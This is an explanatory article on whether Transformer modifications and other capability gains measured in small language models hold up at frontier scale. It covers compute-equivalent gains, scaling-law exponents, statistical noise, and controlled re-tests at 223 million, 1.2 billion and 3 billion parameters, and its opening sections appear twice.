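# Do AI capability improvements found in small models survive at frontier scale?

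## What it means for an improvement to survive at scale

In AI research, a capability improvement is a change to a model's design or training that makes the model perform better at the same cost, or equally well at a lower one. Researchers look for such changes mostly on small models, because large ones are expensive to train. Developers then apply the promising changes to models that take thousands or millions of times more computation to train. Some gains stay the same size in the larger models, others shrink, disappear or turn into losses, and a few grow. Developers want to predict the outcome before paying for a large run. Whether they can also matters to a dispute about which kinds of AI research are easy to check.

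### Training, loss and compute

A language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. It calculates each prediction using adjustable numbers called parameters, which range from a few million in a small research model to hundreds of billions or more in a large one. The parameters start at random values. During training, software feeds text through the model, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and most proposed improvements change either part of the Transformer or how it is trained.

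Researchers track progress by the loss, which is a model's average error in predicting the next token. The error on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a model that gave it a one-in-four chance has an error of ln 4, or about 1.39. The loss cannot reach zero because people do not write fully predictable text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) puts this irreducible part of the loss at 1.9 for the web text used in its experiments, equivalent to giving each correct token a probability of about 15%. Better or bigger models can lower only the rest, called the reducible loss. Users care more about a model's downstream score, its performance on tasks such as question answering, which usually, but not always, improves as the loss falls.

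Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens for a standard Transformer. The same compute can therefore train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. This split affects performance. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed Gopher, with 280 billion, at the same compute (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026).

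Frontier scale is the training compute of the largest current models. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens, using an estimated 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP per model. Each run took about 16 hours on one eight-chip machine. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, three million times as much. It also estimates that the compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, today's frontier runs use about 3,000 times as much compute as those of five years ago.

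Developers test new ideas at a range of sizes before a large training run, because a risk that fails costs more in a larger run, as Epoch AI points out in an article on companies with little compute. Even GPT-4, now an old model, took around 25,000 chips 90 to 100 days to train, according to leaked data cited in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), in the online publication Transformer. The same article quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, on the need to get the algorithm right before the large spend. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, count these smaller experiments among the main costs that come before the final run. The smallest test models need little compute. One with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on a single chip, according to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*.

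Researchers can learn something about large runs from small ones because loss falls in a regular way as models grow. A scaling law is a fitted curve that gives loss as a function of parameters, data or compute. In the best-known early scaling law for language models, from 2020, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050. *Deep Learning for Physicists* stresses that the pattern held over many orders of magnitude. On this curve, ten times the compute lowers loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

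### The compute-equivalent gain

On a curve that flat, a 3% improvement in loss sounds negligible and may be worth almost a doubling of the budget. Researchers therefore convert gains into compute. They call the unmodified model and its training recipe the baseline. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the baseline's compute would have to grow to match the modified model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it like this:

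1. Train the baseline with compute C, using that compute as well as possible, and measure its performance.
2. Train the modified model with the same C and measure its performance.
3. Estimate C′, the compute at which the baseline would perform as well as the modified model.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 2 improves the model as much as doubling the compute budget would. A gain of 1 means the change has no effect, and a gain below 1 means it makes the model worse.

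The size of a gain depends on how performance is measured. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, which trains an already trained model further on human examples and preferences, has a gain above 3,900 for following instructions and none on many other language tasks. The gain can also depend on the amount of compute used, so Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function of compute. If the gain changes with compute, it is scale-dependent, and a single figure from one small run does not describe it.

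### How a gain changes as compute grows

As models get larger, a gain can stay constant, grow, or shrink while its factor remains above 1. It can also vanish, when the factor reaches 1 and the change no longer makes a difference, or reverse, when the factor drops below 1 and the modified model is worse than the baseline.

An invented example shows how small a difference between two curves is enough to turn a good result into a bad one. Let x be compute in units of one small run. Suppose that the baseline's reducible loss is x^-0.05 and the modified model's is 0.97·x^-0.045. Neither formula describes a real system, though the baseline's exponent has the size of the one from 2020. In the small run, at x = 1, the modified model has a 3% lower loss, but its loss then falls slightly more slowly. To get the gain, set the baseline's loss at compute C′ equal to the modified model's loss at x:

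C′^-0.05 = 0.97·x^-0.045, so C′ = 0.97^-20 · x^0.9, and C′/x ≈ 1.84·x^-0.1.

| Compute x (invented example) | Baseline's reducible loss | Modified model's reducible loss | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.970 | 1.84 |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.875 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.788 | 1.16 |
| about 440 | 0.738 | 0.738 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.711 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.641 | 0.73 |

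At 10,000 times the small run's compute, the modified model does only as well as a baseline that had 73% of the budget. Shrinking, vanishing and reversing are here stretches of a single curve, and the size of the final model decides which of them the developer meets. (Gundlach and colleagues start from the baseline's compute and ask how much less the modified model needs. That convention gives 1.97 and 0.71 at the two ends of the table, with the crossing in the same place.)

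At x = 10, a careful researcher could detect that the gain is shrinking, but only by distinguishing a loss of 0.875 from the 0.865 that a constant gain would have produced. The gap in loss between the two models is an unreliable measure of the gain by itself. If the modified model had kept the baseline's exponent, its gain would be 1.84 at every size, but the gap would still narrow from 0.030 at x = 1 to 0.019 at x = 10,000 because both curves flatten.

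Some measured gains grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older design it displaced, and found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. They judged the gain from smaller changes made to Transformers since 2017 to be roughly constant, with fitted exponents of 0.093 for the modern version and 0.089 for the old one. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a gain that grows with compute for an architecture called Untied-Grow, based on exponents of 0.1168 against 0.1113. Yet the ratio of the exponents is about 1.05 in both papers, so whether a gain is called constant or growing depends partly on the range of compute considered. A ratio of 1.05 barely shows across a few small runs, but over a millionfold increase in compute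 it would nearly double the gain, if the fitted curves held that far.

A gain can also shrink and then grow. The Chinchilla project changed the accepted rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens. Gundlach and colleagues' formula for the gain from this change gives about 2.6× at 10^16 FLOP, 1.0× (no gain) at 10^19 and 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22. A similar calculation in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives 1.75× at the scale of GPT-2 and 4× at the scale of Google's much larger PaLM. These numbers come from fitted curves, not pairs of training runs, but if they are right, a test at 10^19 FLOP would have found little or no gain.

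That case points to the opposite error from the one in the invented example. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, define "compute-dependent" advances as those that help little, or even do harm, at low compute but help a lot at high compute. Researchers who screen ideas on small models would discard such a change, and it would go unpublished. Fitting a curve to each method can show whether the one that does worse at small scale improves faster with compute. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) includes this check for methods that spend part of the budget on artificial data before natural text. These methods did no better than the baseline at three budgets between 1 × 10^18 and 9 × 10^18 FLOP, and none had a significantly larger exponent. I would not put much weight on that null result, because a difference in exponent like Untied-Grow's would change the gain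 by only about 11% over this ninefold range.

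## What it means for an improvement to survive at scale

In AI research, a capability improvement is a change to a model's design or training that makes the model perform better at the same cost, or equally well at a lower one. Researchers look for such changes mostly on small models, because large ones are expensive to train. Developers then apply the promising ones to models that take thousands or millions of times more computation. At that scale, some gains stay the same size, a few grow, and others shrink, disappear or turn into losses. Developers want to know which will happen before they pay for the large run. The answer also bears on a dispute about which kinds of AI research are easy to check.

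### Training, loss and compute

A language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It calculates each prediction using adjustable numbers called parameters. A small research model may have a few million parameters, while a large model may have hundreds of billions or more. The parameters start at random values. During training, software feeds text through the model, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and most proposed improvements change either part of the Transformer or the procedure that trains it.

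Researchers track progress by the loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token; lower is better. The error on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, so a model that gave it a one in four chance has an error of ln 4, about 1.39. No model can bring the loss to zero, because people do not write fully predictable text. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) put this irreducible part at 1.9 for the web text they trained on in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, equivalent to giving the right token a chance of about 15% every time. Better or bigger models can lower only the remainder, the reducible loss. Users care more about a model's downstream score, its performance on tasks such as question answering, which usually but not always improves as the loss falls.

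Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens for a standard Transformer. The same compute can therefore train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. This choice affects performance. With the same compute, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026).

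In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens. Each run took about 16 hours on one machine with eight chips and used about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP by the formula. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, three million times as much, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Frontier scale is the training compute of the largest current models. For language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run that reached frontier scale five years ago would fall short today by a factor of about 3,000.

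A risk that fails costs more in a larger run, as Epoch AI points out in an article on companies with little compute, so developers first test ideas at a range of sizes. Even GPT-4, now an old model, took around 25,000 chips 90 to 100 days to train, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), an article in the online publication Transformer that relies on leaked data. The article also quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, on the need to get the algorithm right before spending heavily. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that most of the compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never release. At the bottom of the range, a model of 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on a single chip, according to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) in *Small-Scale Experiments*.

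Researchers can learn something about large training runs from small ones because loss falls in a regular way as models grow. A scaling law is a fitted curve that gives loss as a function of parameters, data or compute. In the best-known early scaling law for language models, from 2020, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050. *Deep Learning for Physicists* stresses that this pattern held over many orders of magnitude. Because the exponent is so small, ten times the compute lowers loss by only 11% on this curve, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

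### The compute-equivalent gain

On a curve that flat, a 3% improvement in loss sounds negligible and may be worth almost a doubling of the budget. Researchers therefore convert gains into compute. They call the unmodified model and its training recipe the baseline. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the baseline's compute would have to grow to match the modified model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it like this:

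1. Train the baseline with compute C, using that compute as well as possible, and measure its performance.
2. Train the modified model with the same C and measure its performance.
3. Estimate C′, the compute at which the baseline would perform as well as the modified model.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 2 means the change improves the model as much as doubling the compute would. A gain of 1 means it has no effect, and a gain below 1 means it makes the model worse.

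The figure for a gain applies only to a particular measure of performance. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, which further trains an already trained model on human examples and preferences, has a gain above 3,900 for following instructions and none on many other language tasks. The figure also applies only to a particular amount of compute, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute. If the gain changes with compute, it is a scale-dependent gain, and a single figure from a small run does not describe it.

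### How a gain changes as compute grows

As models get larger, a gain can grow, stay constant, or shrink while its factor remains above 1. It vanishes if the factor reaches 1, where the change no longer makes a difference, and reverses if the factor drops below 1, where the modified model is worse than the baseline.

An invented example shows how small a difference between two curves is enough to turn a good result into a bad one. Let x be compute in units of one small run. Suppose that the baseline's reducible loss is x^-0.05 and the modified model's is 0.97·x^-0.045. Neither formula describes a real system, though the baseline's exponent has the size of the one from 2020. In the small run, at x = 1, the modified model has a 3% lower loss, but its loss then falls slightly more slowly. To get the gain, set the baseline's loss at compute C′ equal to the modified model's loss at x:

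C′^-0.05 = 0.97·x^-0.045, so C′ = 0.97^-20 · x^0.9, and C′/x ≈ 1.84·x^-0.1.

| Compute x (invented example) | Baseline's reducible loss | Modified model's reducible loss | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.970 | 1.84 |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.875 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.788 | 1.16 |
| about 440 | 0.738 | 0.738 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.711 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.641 | 0.73 |

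At 10,000 times the small run's compute, the modified model does only as well as a baseline that had 73% of the budget. Shrinking, vanishing and reversing are here stretches of a single curve, and the size of the final model decides which of them the developer meets. (Gundlach and colleagues start from the baseline's compute and ask how much less the modified model needs. That convention gives 1.97 and 0.71 at the two ends of the table, with the crossing in the same place.)

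A careful researcher could detect the problem at x = 10, but only by distinguishing a loss of 0.875 from the 0.865 that a constant gain would have produced. The gap in loss alone is a poor measure of the gain. If the modified model had kept the baseline's exponent, its gain would be 1.84 at every size, but the gap would still narrow from 0.030 at x = 1 to 0.019 at x = 10,000 because both curves flatten.

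Some measured gains grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM, the older design that the Transformer displaced, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. They judged a set of smaller, later changes to the Transformer to be roughly constant in value, with fitted exponents of 0.093 for the modern version and 0.089 for the old one. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a growing gain for an architecture called Untied-Grow, based on exponents of 0.1168 against 0.1113. The ratio of the two exponents is about 1.05 in both papers, so whether a gain is called constant or growing depends partly on the range of compute considered. A ratio of 1.05 is hard to detect across a few small runs, but it would nearly double the gain over a millionfold increase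 in compute if the fitted curves held that far.

A gain can also shrink and then grow. The Chinchilla project changed the accepted rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens. A formula derived by Gundlach and colleagues puts the gain from that change at a factor of about 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP, 1.0 at 10^19 and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar calculation, with a gain of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 at the scale of Google's much larger PaLM. These numbers come from fitted curves, not pairs of training runs, but if they are right, a test at 10^19 FLOP would have found little or no gain.

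Small tests can therefore reject good ideas as well as pass bad ones. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, define "compute-dependent" advances as those that bring little benefit, or even harm, at low compute and a large benefit at high compute. Researchers who screen ideas on small models would discard such a change, and it would be missing from the published record. Fitting a curve to each method can reveal such changes by showing whether the weaker method improves faster with compute. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) includes this check for methods that spend part of the budget on artificial data before natural text. None of these methods beat the baseline at any of three budgets between 1 × 10^18 and 9 × 10^18 FLOP, and none had a significantly larger exponent. But the budgets span only a ninefold range, over which a difference in exponent like Untied-Grow's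 would change the gain by about 11%.

### Lost gains that have nothing to do with scale

When an improvement from a small model fails to appear in a large one, the cause is often something other than scale, though people tend to say that it "didn't scale".

Sometimes the gain measured in a small model was never real. Two runs of the same recipe give slightly different results if they use different random seeds (the number that sets the starting parameters and the order of the data), and this variation is called the noise floor. Zhao and colleagues trained their baseline three times and got average accuracies of 0.4820, 0.4815 and 0.4853 on twelve benchmarks, so if a new method scores 0.003 higher in a single run, the difference may be due to luck.

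An unfair comparison can also make a worthless method look like an improvement. This can happen when a researcher carefully tunes the new method's hyperparameters but leaves the baseline's at their defaults. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. The problem is worst in small models, where fewer settings work well. When Lourie and colleagues drew settings at random, 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, and 28.1% did at 134 million. Someone who tries four random settings therefore has a 28% chance of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73% chance with the larger. An advantage over a badly tuned baseline will thus tend to fade as models grow, and on a plot this looks the same as a failure to scale.

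Other gains are real but limited to one codebase or one task. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt many published modifications in a single codebase and compared them with a baseline of 223 million parameters. Most did not help meaningfully. Those that did were mostly minor changes or had come from the codebase the team was using, and the team conjectured that gains may depend strongly on details of implementation. The team also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review its code, and all six who replied confirmed it, so errors in the rebuilding are a less likely explanation for at least some of the methods. Since the study did not test the modifications at larger sizes, its negative results cannot show that scale was the cause.

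An improvement fails to scale only if its gain holds up under fair comparison at one size and then falls as compute grows. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) contains a clear example, involving how many times to repeat a limited stock of text. With text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions gave a lower average loss than 24 in a model of 35 million parameters. At 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave the lower average loss, by 0.139.

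Some results don't show clearly whether an improvement survives at scale. HybridNorm rearranges the steps that keep a Transformer's internal values in a stable range. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, it passed a strict significance test at 1.2 billion parameters, but at 3 billion its training broke down with all three seeds. The method itself may not be at fault, because the team used the same training recipe for every method and size, and they acknowledge that a better-tuned one might have prevented the breakdown. Finding out would require retuning at the larger size, where each attempt takes more compute.

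### Why it matters who can read the number

Capabilities research, which tries to make models more able, has a reputation for being easier to check than alignment research, which tries to make them behave as people intend. The reason usually given is that progress in capabilities can be measured with a number. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives loss on internet text as the standard example, while noting that capabilities research also needs the judgment and interpretation of ordinary science. Anyone with a few chips can measure a small model's loss within hours. But if gains depend on scale, what matters is the gain at frontier scale, and only an organisation that can pay for runs of that size can measure it directly. Everyone else has to infer it, so for them capabilities research is easy to check only if that inference is reliable. Lourie and colleagues give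 some reason for optimism. Using thoroughly tuned models of at most 268 million parameters, they recovered a conclusion that had taken the field years to reach, that normalizing a Transformer's internal values before each block, instead of after it, works better as models grow.

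## Controlled re-tests of Transformer modifications

The most direct way to check a published improvement is to rebuild it. In a controlled re-test, one team implements many published modifications in the same codebase, trains each on the same data with the same settings, and compares them all with a single baseline. This removes the advantage a new method can get from uneven tuning. Narang and colleagues did this in 2021 for modifications from the Transformer's first few years, and Zhao and colleagues did it in 2026 for a mostly newer set. Both teams concluded that most modifications do not help. Only the later team varied model size, by a factor of just 2.5, so the two studies are better evidence about whether published gains are real than about whether they persist at larger scale.

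### Fifty-one variants at 223 million parameters

Narang and colleagues wanted to know why practitioners used so few of the changes that researchers had proposed. Their main comparison has 51 variants, from new activation functions (the nonlinear functions inside each layer) to complete replacements for parts of the architecture. All but a few variants roughly matched the baseline in either parameters or operations. They trained every model on about 34 billion tokens of web text, then trained it further on language understanding, summarization, and answering factual questions from memory. They also trained a separate copy of each model on English–German translation.

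Fifteen of the 51 variants finished the main training run with a lower loss than the baseline, but the count flatters them:

- Five are versions of one idea, the gated linear unit, which multiplies two transformed copies of a layer's input together. The best of these, SwiGLU, reached a loss of 1.789 against the baseline's 1.838.
- Three have two to five times the baseline's parameters, although they use only some of them for each token.
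- One slows training by more than a third.
- Five beat the baseline by only about 0.01 or less. The final losses come from single runs, and repeated baseline runs already differed by about 0.005 early in training.

The remaining change, RMS normalization, is a less computationally demanding way of rescaling a layer's internal values. It lowered the loss to 1.821 and sped up training. SwiGLU and RMS normalization have since become standard, and the baseline that Zhao and colleagues used five years later contains both. So at least two changes that improved results at 223 million parameters were adopted in much larger models, though adoption does not show how large their gains are there.

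The team considered five explanations for the many failures and favoured one, that modifications often do not carry over from one implementation or application to another. It thought a peculiar codebase was an unlikely cause, because a co-author of the original Transformer paper had written it and other groups had reached record results with it. It doubted that the tasks were unrepresentative, because they covered most common uses of the Transformer. It also thought programming errors unlikely, because inventors of the modifications had reviewed some of the code. The team argued against poor tuning as the cause because a truly useful improvement should work without special settings, and a few methods should have worked by chance with the shared settings.

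The argument about tuning is the weakest step. Practitioners had chosen the shared settings because they suited models like the baseline, so the settings favored those models. The team switched to a different optimizer (the rule that turns errors into parameter updates) for two groups of methods that did badly with the usual one. It also tried tuning the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Of 25 configurations, only two beat the first attempt. The best lowered the early loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the baseline's 2.182. This shows that tuning cannot make every method competitive, but it is a single case, and tuning closed more than half of the gap.

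The study tested whether modifications transfer between codebases and tasks, but not between model sizes. A change that failed at 223 million parameters might still help at 200 billion, and SwiGLU's benefit could in principle have been limited to small models.

### What four of the newer modifications change

Each layer of a Transformer has two parts. Attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. For attention, the model computes three lists of numbers from every token: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. A function called softmax turns the scores z into weights:

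weight of token i = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j)

The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads.

QK-Norm rescales every query and key to a standard size before multiplying them, which stops the attention scores from growing out of control during training. *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (Ramapuram, Danieli et al., 2024) found that QK-Norm made language models' results depend much less on the learning rate.

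Softpick lets attention ignore tokens completely. Under softmax, a head that has found nothing relevant must still put its weight somewhere, and it often puts it on the first token of the text. This habit goes along with extremely large internal values, which make a model hard to compress. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, proposed this replacement:

weight of token i = max(e^(z_i) − 1, 0) / (sum of |e^(z_j) − 1|)

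Any token with a score of zero or less gets no weight, and the weights don't have to add up to 1. Zhao and colleagues tested a different method under the same name. They computed the ordinary softmax weights, subtracted 1/n from each (where n is the number of tokens), and set negative results to zero.

Sigmoid attention removes the competition between tokens by converting each score separately into a number between 0 and 1, using 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In a long text these numbers add up to far too much, so Ramapuram and colleagues first subtract ln n from every score, where n is the number of tokens. Zhao and colleagues instead divide each sigmoid output by n, and add a learnable shift to the scores that starts at zero. A made-up text of four tokens shows that these similar-looking corrections behave very differently.

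| Score | Softmax | Softpick, published | Softpick, re-test | Sigmoid, published | Sigmoid, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| −1 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 1.34 | 0.60 |

Dividing by n also caps each token's weight at 1/n, which is about 0.001 for the 1,024-token sequences that Zhao and colleagues trained on. With softmax or the published version of sigmoid attention, one token can receive a weight close to 1.

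HybridNorm mixes two ways of normalizing a model's internal values. Most current models normalize the input of each part of a layer (Pre-Norm). The original Transformer normalized after adding the part's output back to its input (Post-Norm), which often gives better final results but makes deep models hard to train. *HybridNorm* (Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses Post-Norm for the feed-forward network and normalizes the queries, keys and values within attention. Zhao and colleagues left out that normalization within attention and used plain Pre-Norm there instead. Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues had tested this combination as a separate method, called Pre-Post.

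Zhao and colleagues disclose that they simplified two more methods, Selective Attention and HyperConnections. At least five of the modifications they tested therefore differ from the published designs, and their results for these five are evidence about variants of the published methods. A review by the inventors, like the one Narang and colleagues arranged, would probably have caught the three undisclosed differences.

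### Results at 1.2 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues tested 19 modifications (they report 20, but that includes the baseline). They chose modifications to cover attention, feed-forward networks, normalization and the connections between layers, and required each to have a published result from a model of at least 0.5 billion parameters. The selection is not random, and the team limits its conclusion to this set. They trained every model on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings. (The stated batch size and number of steps multiply to 46 billion tokens, but 23 billion matches the size of the dataset, so the batch size is probably a mistake.) They averaged each model's accuracy over twelve tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions about science, everyday situations and short texts.

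Most of the differences were below one percentage point, so interpreting them requires an estimate of how much scores vary by chance. The three baseline runs had a standard deviation of 0.21 points. The team divided each method's difference from the baseline average by 0.21 to get a z-score. If the noise were normally distributed with a standard deviation of exactly 0.21, a z-score above 2 or below −2 would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

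A 5% risk of a false positive is acceptable for a single test but too high for each of 19. If none of the 19 modifications had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 62% chance that at least one passed (1 − 0.95^19). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. A modification then passes only if its p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the modification had no effect, is below 0.05/19, or about 0.0026 (a z-score of about 3).

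Before correction, six modifications were better than the baseline, six were worse and seven were indistinguishable from it. After correction, two of the improvements (Softpick and HybridNorm) and five of the declines remained. The table shows the twelve modifications that the team also trained at 3 billion parameters, with differences from the baseline in percentage points.

| Modification | What it changes | 1.2B | z-score | 3B |
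|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick (re-test version) | Sets small attention weights to zero | +0.93 | +4.5 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm (re-test version) | Mixes Pre-Norm and Post-Norm | +0.67 | +3.2 | diverged |
| QK-Norm | Normalizes queries and keys | +0.53 | +2.5 | +1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalizes before and after each part | +0.51 | +2.5 | +0.99 |
| ReLU² | Uses another activation function | +0.49 | +2.4 | +0.93 |
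| Selective Attention | Learns to play down distracting tokens | +0.45 | +2.2 | +1.07 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Adds another gated linear unit to QK-Norm | +0.34 | +1.6 | +1.69 |
| Selective + QK-Norm | Combines the two | +0.23 | +1.1 | +1.18 |
| HyperConnections | Runs parallel connections between layers | −2.03 | −9.8 | diverged |
| AttnRes | Uses attention to mix earlier layers' outputs | −6.11 | −29.5 | −6.67 |
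| SSMax | Multiplies scores by the logarithm of n | −6.21 | −29.9 | diverged |
| Sigmoid attention | Replaces softmax with separate weights | −16.12 | −77.7 | −18.03 |

The large losses are beyond doubt as measurements. The two improvements are less certain than their z-scores suggest, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation stretches from about half the estimate to six times it. A t-test that allows for this uncertainty gives p-values of about 0.06 for Softpick's first run and 0.11 for HybridNorm's, so neither would be statistically significant, even without correction for multiple comparisons. The team also gives conflicting descriptions of the repeat runs, writing in one place that each seed changed the order of the training data and in another that the order stayed fixed. If it stayed fixed,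 the noise floor leaves out one source of variation.

Softpick has better support than HybridNorm because the team trained it three times, and all three runs scored higher than all three baseline runs. The team's test on these six runs gives p = 0.0053, which would be convincing if only one method had been tested but is above the threshold of 0.0026 that corrects for testing many. If the noise is the same for every method, it can be estimated more reliably by pooling the baseline, Softpick and QK-Norm runs (three of each). Softpick's p-value then drops to about 0.0006, below the threshold, while the p-value for HybridNorm's single run is about 0.013, still above it. So the gain from the simplified Softpick is probably real, but HybridNorm's was never firmly established at 1.2 billion parameters.

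A strict threshold can also reject modifications that help a little. A method had to beat the baseline by about 0.63 points to pass, while the baseline gained only 1.6 points when the team went from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters, with about 2.5 times the compute. At that rate, 0.63 points corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4. (The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since adding parameters without adding text is an inefficient use of compute.) A modification equivalent to 15% or 20% more training compute would therefore usually have failed, even though developers would find it useful. QK-Norm, Sandwich Norm and ReLU² also pass under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which tolerates a few false discoveries but limits their expected share. I would therefore read "most modifications do not transfer" as "most have no large benefit under the baseline's settings", since the data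 do not rule out several small benefits.

### From 1.2 to 3 billion parameters

At 3 billion parameters, all seven candidate improvements that finished training beat the baseline, including two that had been within the noise at the smaller size. Both harmful methods that finished remained harmful. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a test at 1.2 billion parameters shows whether a modification helps but not which modification helps most.

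All seven methods beat the baseline at the larger size, but every comparison uses the same single baseline run. If that run was unlucky, all seven methods would look better than they are. Six of the seven gains roughly doubled or more, which hints that this may have happened. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, because even the smallest gain, 0.93 points, is large compared with the noise measured at 1.2 billion parameters. Confirming this would require repeated runs at the larger size.

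The ranking of the seven methods changed a lot between the two sizes. Softpick fell from first of the seven to sixth, and QK-Norm with GeGLU rose from sixth to first. The team reports a rank correlation of −0.27 between the two sizes (1 would mean the same order, −1 the reverse), but the correlation calculated from the published scores is −0.43. With only seven methods, neither value is distinguishable from zero. The seven scores at 3 billion parameters are within 0.75 points of one another, so noise alone could have produced much of the change in ranking.

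The three best models at 3 billion parameters all use QK-Norm, a pattern that may be more than noise. Their average advantage grew from 0.4 to 1.4 points, while that of the other four grew from 0.6 to 1.0. QK-Norm limits the size of attention scores, which could plausibly matter more in larger models because their training is less stable. Zhuo and colleagues also measured a small benefit from QK-Norm at 550 million parameters in a different codebase. QK-Norm is therefore the best candidate here for a gain that grows with scale, although single runs at two neighbouring sizes cannot establish that it does.

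A 2.5-fold increase in compute is a small step for testing the effect of scale. The hypothetical gain described earlier, which lost 60% of its value over a ten-thousandfold increase, would lose only 9% over this one. The amount of text per parameter also fell, from 19 tokens to fewer than 8, so the larger models differed from the smaller ones in more than size.

Training with HybridNorm diverged at 3 billion parameters, meaning that the numbers in the calculation grew until the computer could no longer represent them. All three seeds diverged between steps 2,800 and 3,500, shortly after the learning rate peaked, so an unlucky seed was not the cause. Zhao and colleagues attribute the divergence to a known weakness of Post-Norm, which lets the variation in internal values build up with depth, and the larger model had 28 layers instead of 24.

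The re-test left out the normalization of queries, keys and values, so it does not show that the published HybridNorm fails at this size. Analysis by Zhuo and colleagues suggests that this normalization is what keeps training stable. They trained the full method without trouble in a 29-layer model of 543 million parameters, where ordinary Post-Norm did not converge. When they omitted only the normalization of the values, a 550-million-parameter model diverged. Their results also depended on how the parameters were initialized. With the most common initialization, HybridNorm was slightly worse than Pre-Norm, and it did better only with a method that starts some of the parameters smaller in deeper models.

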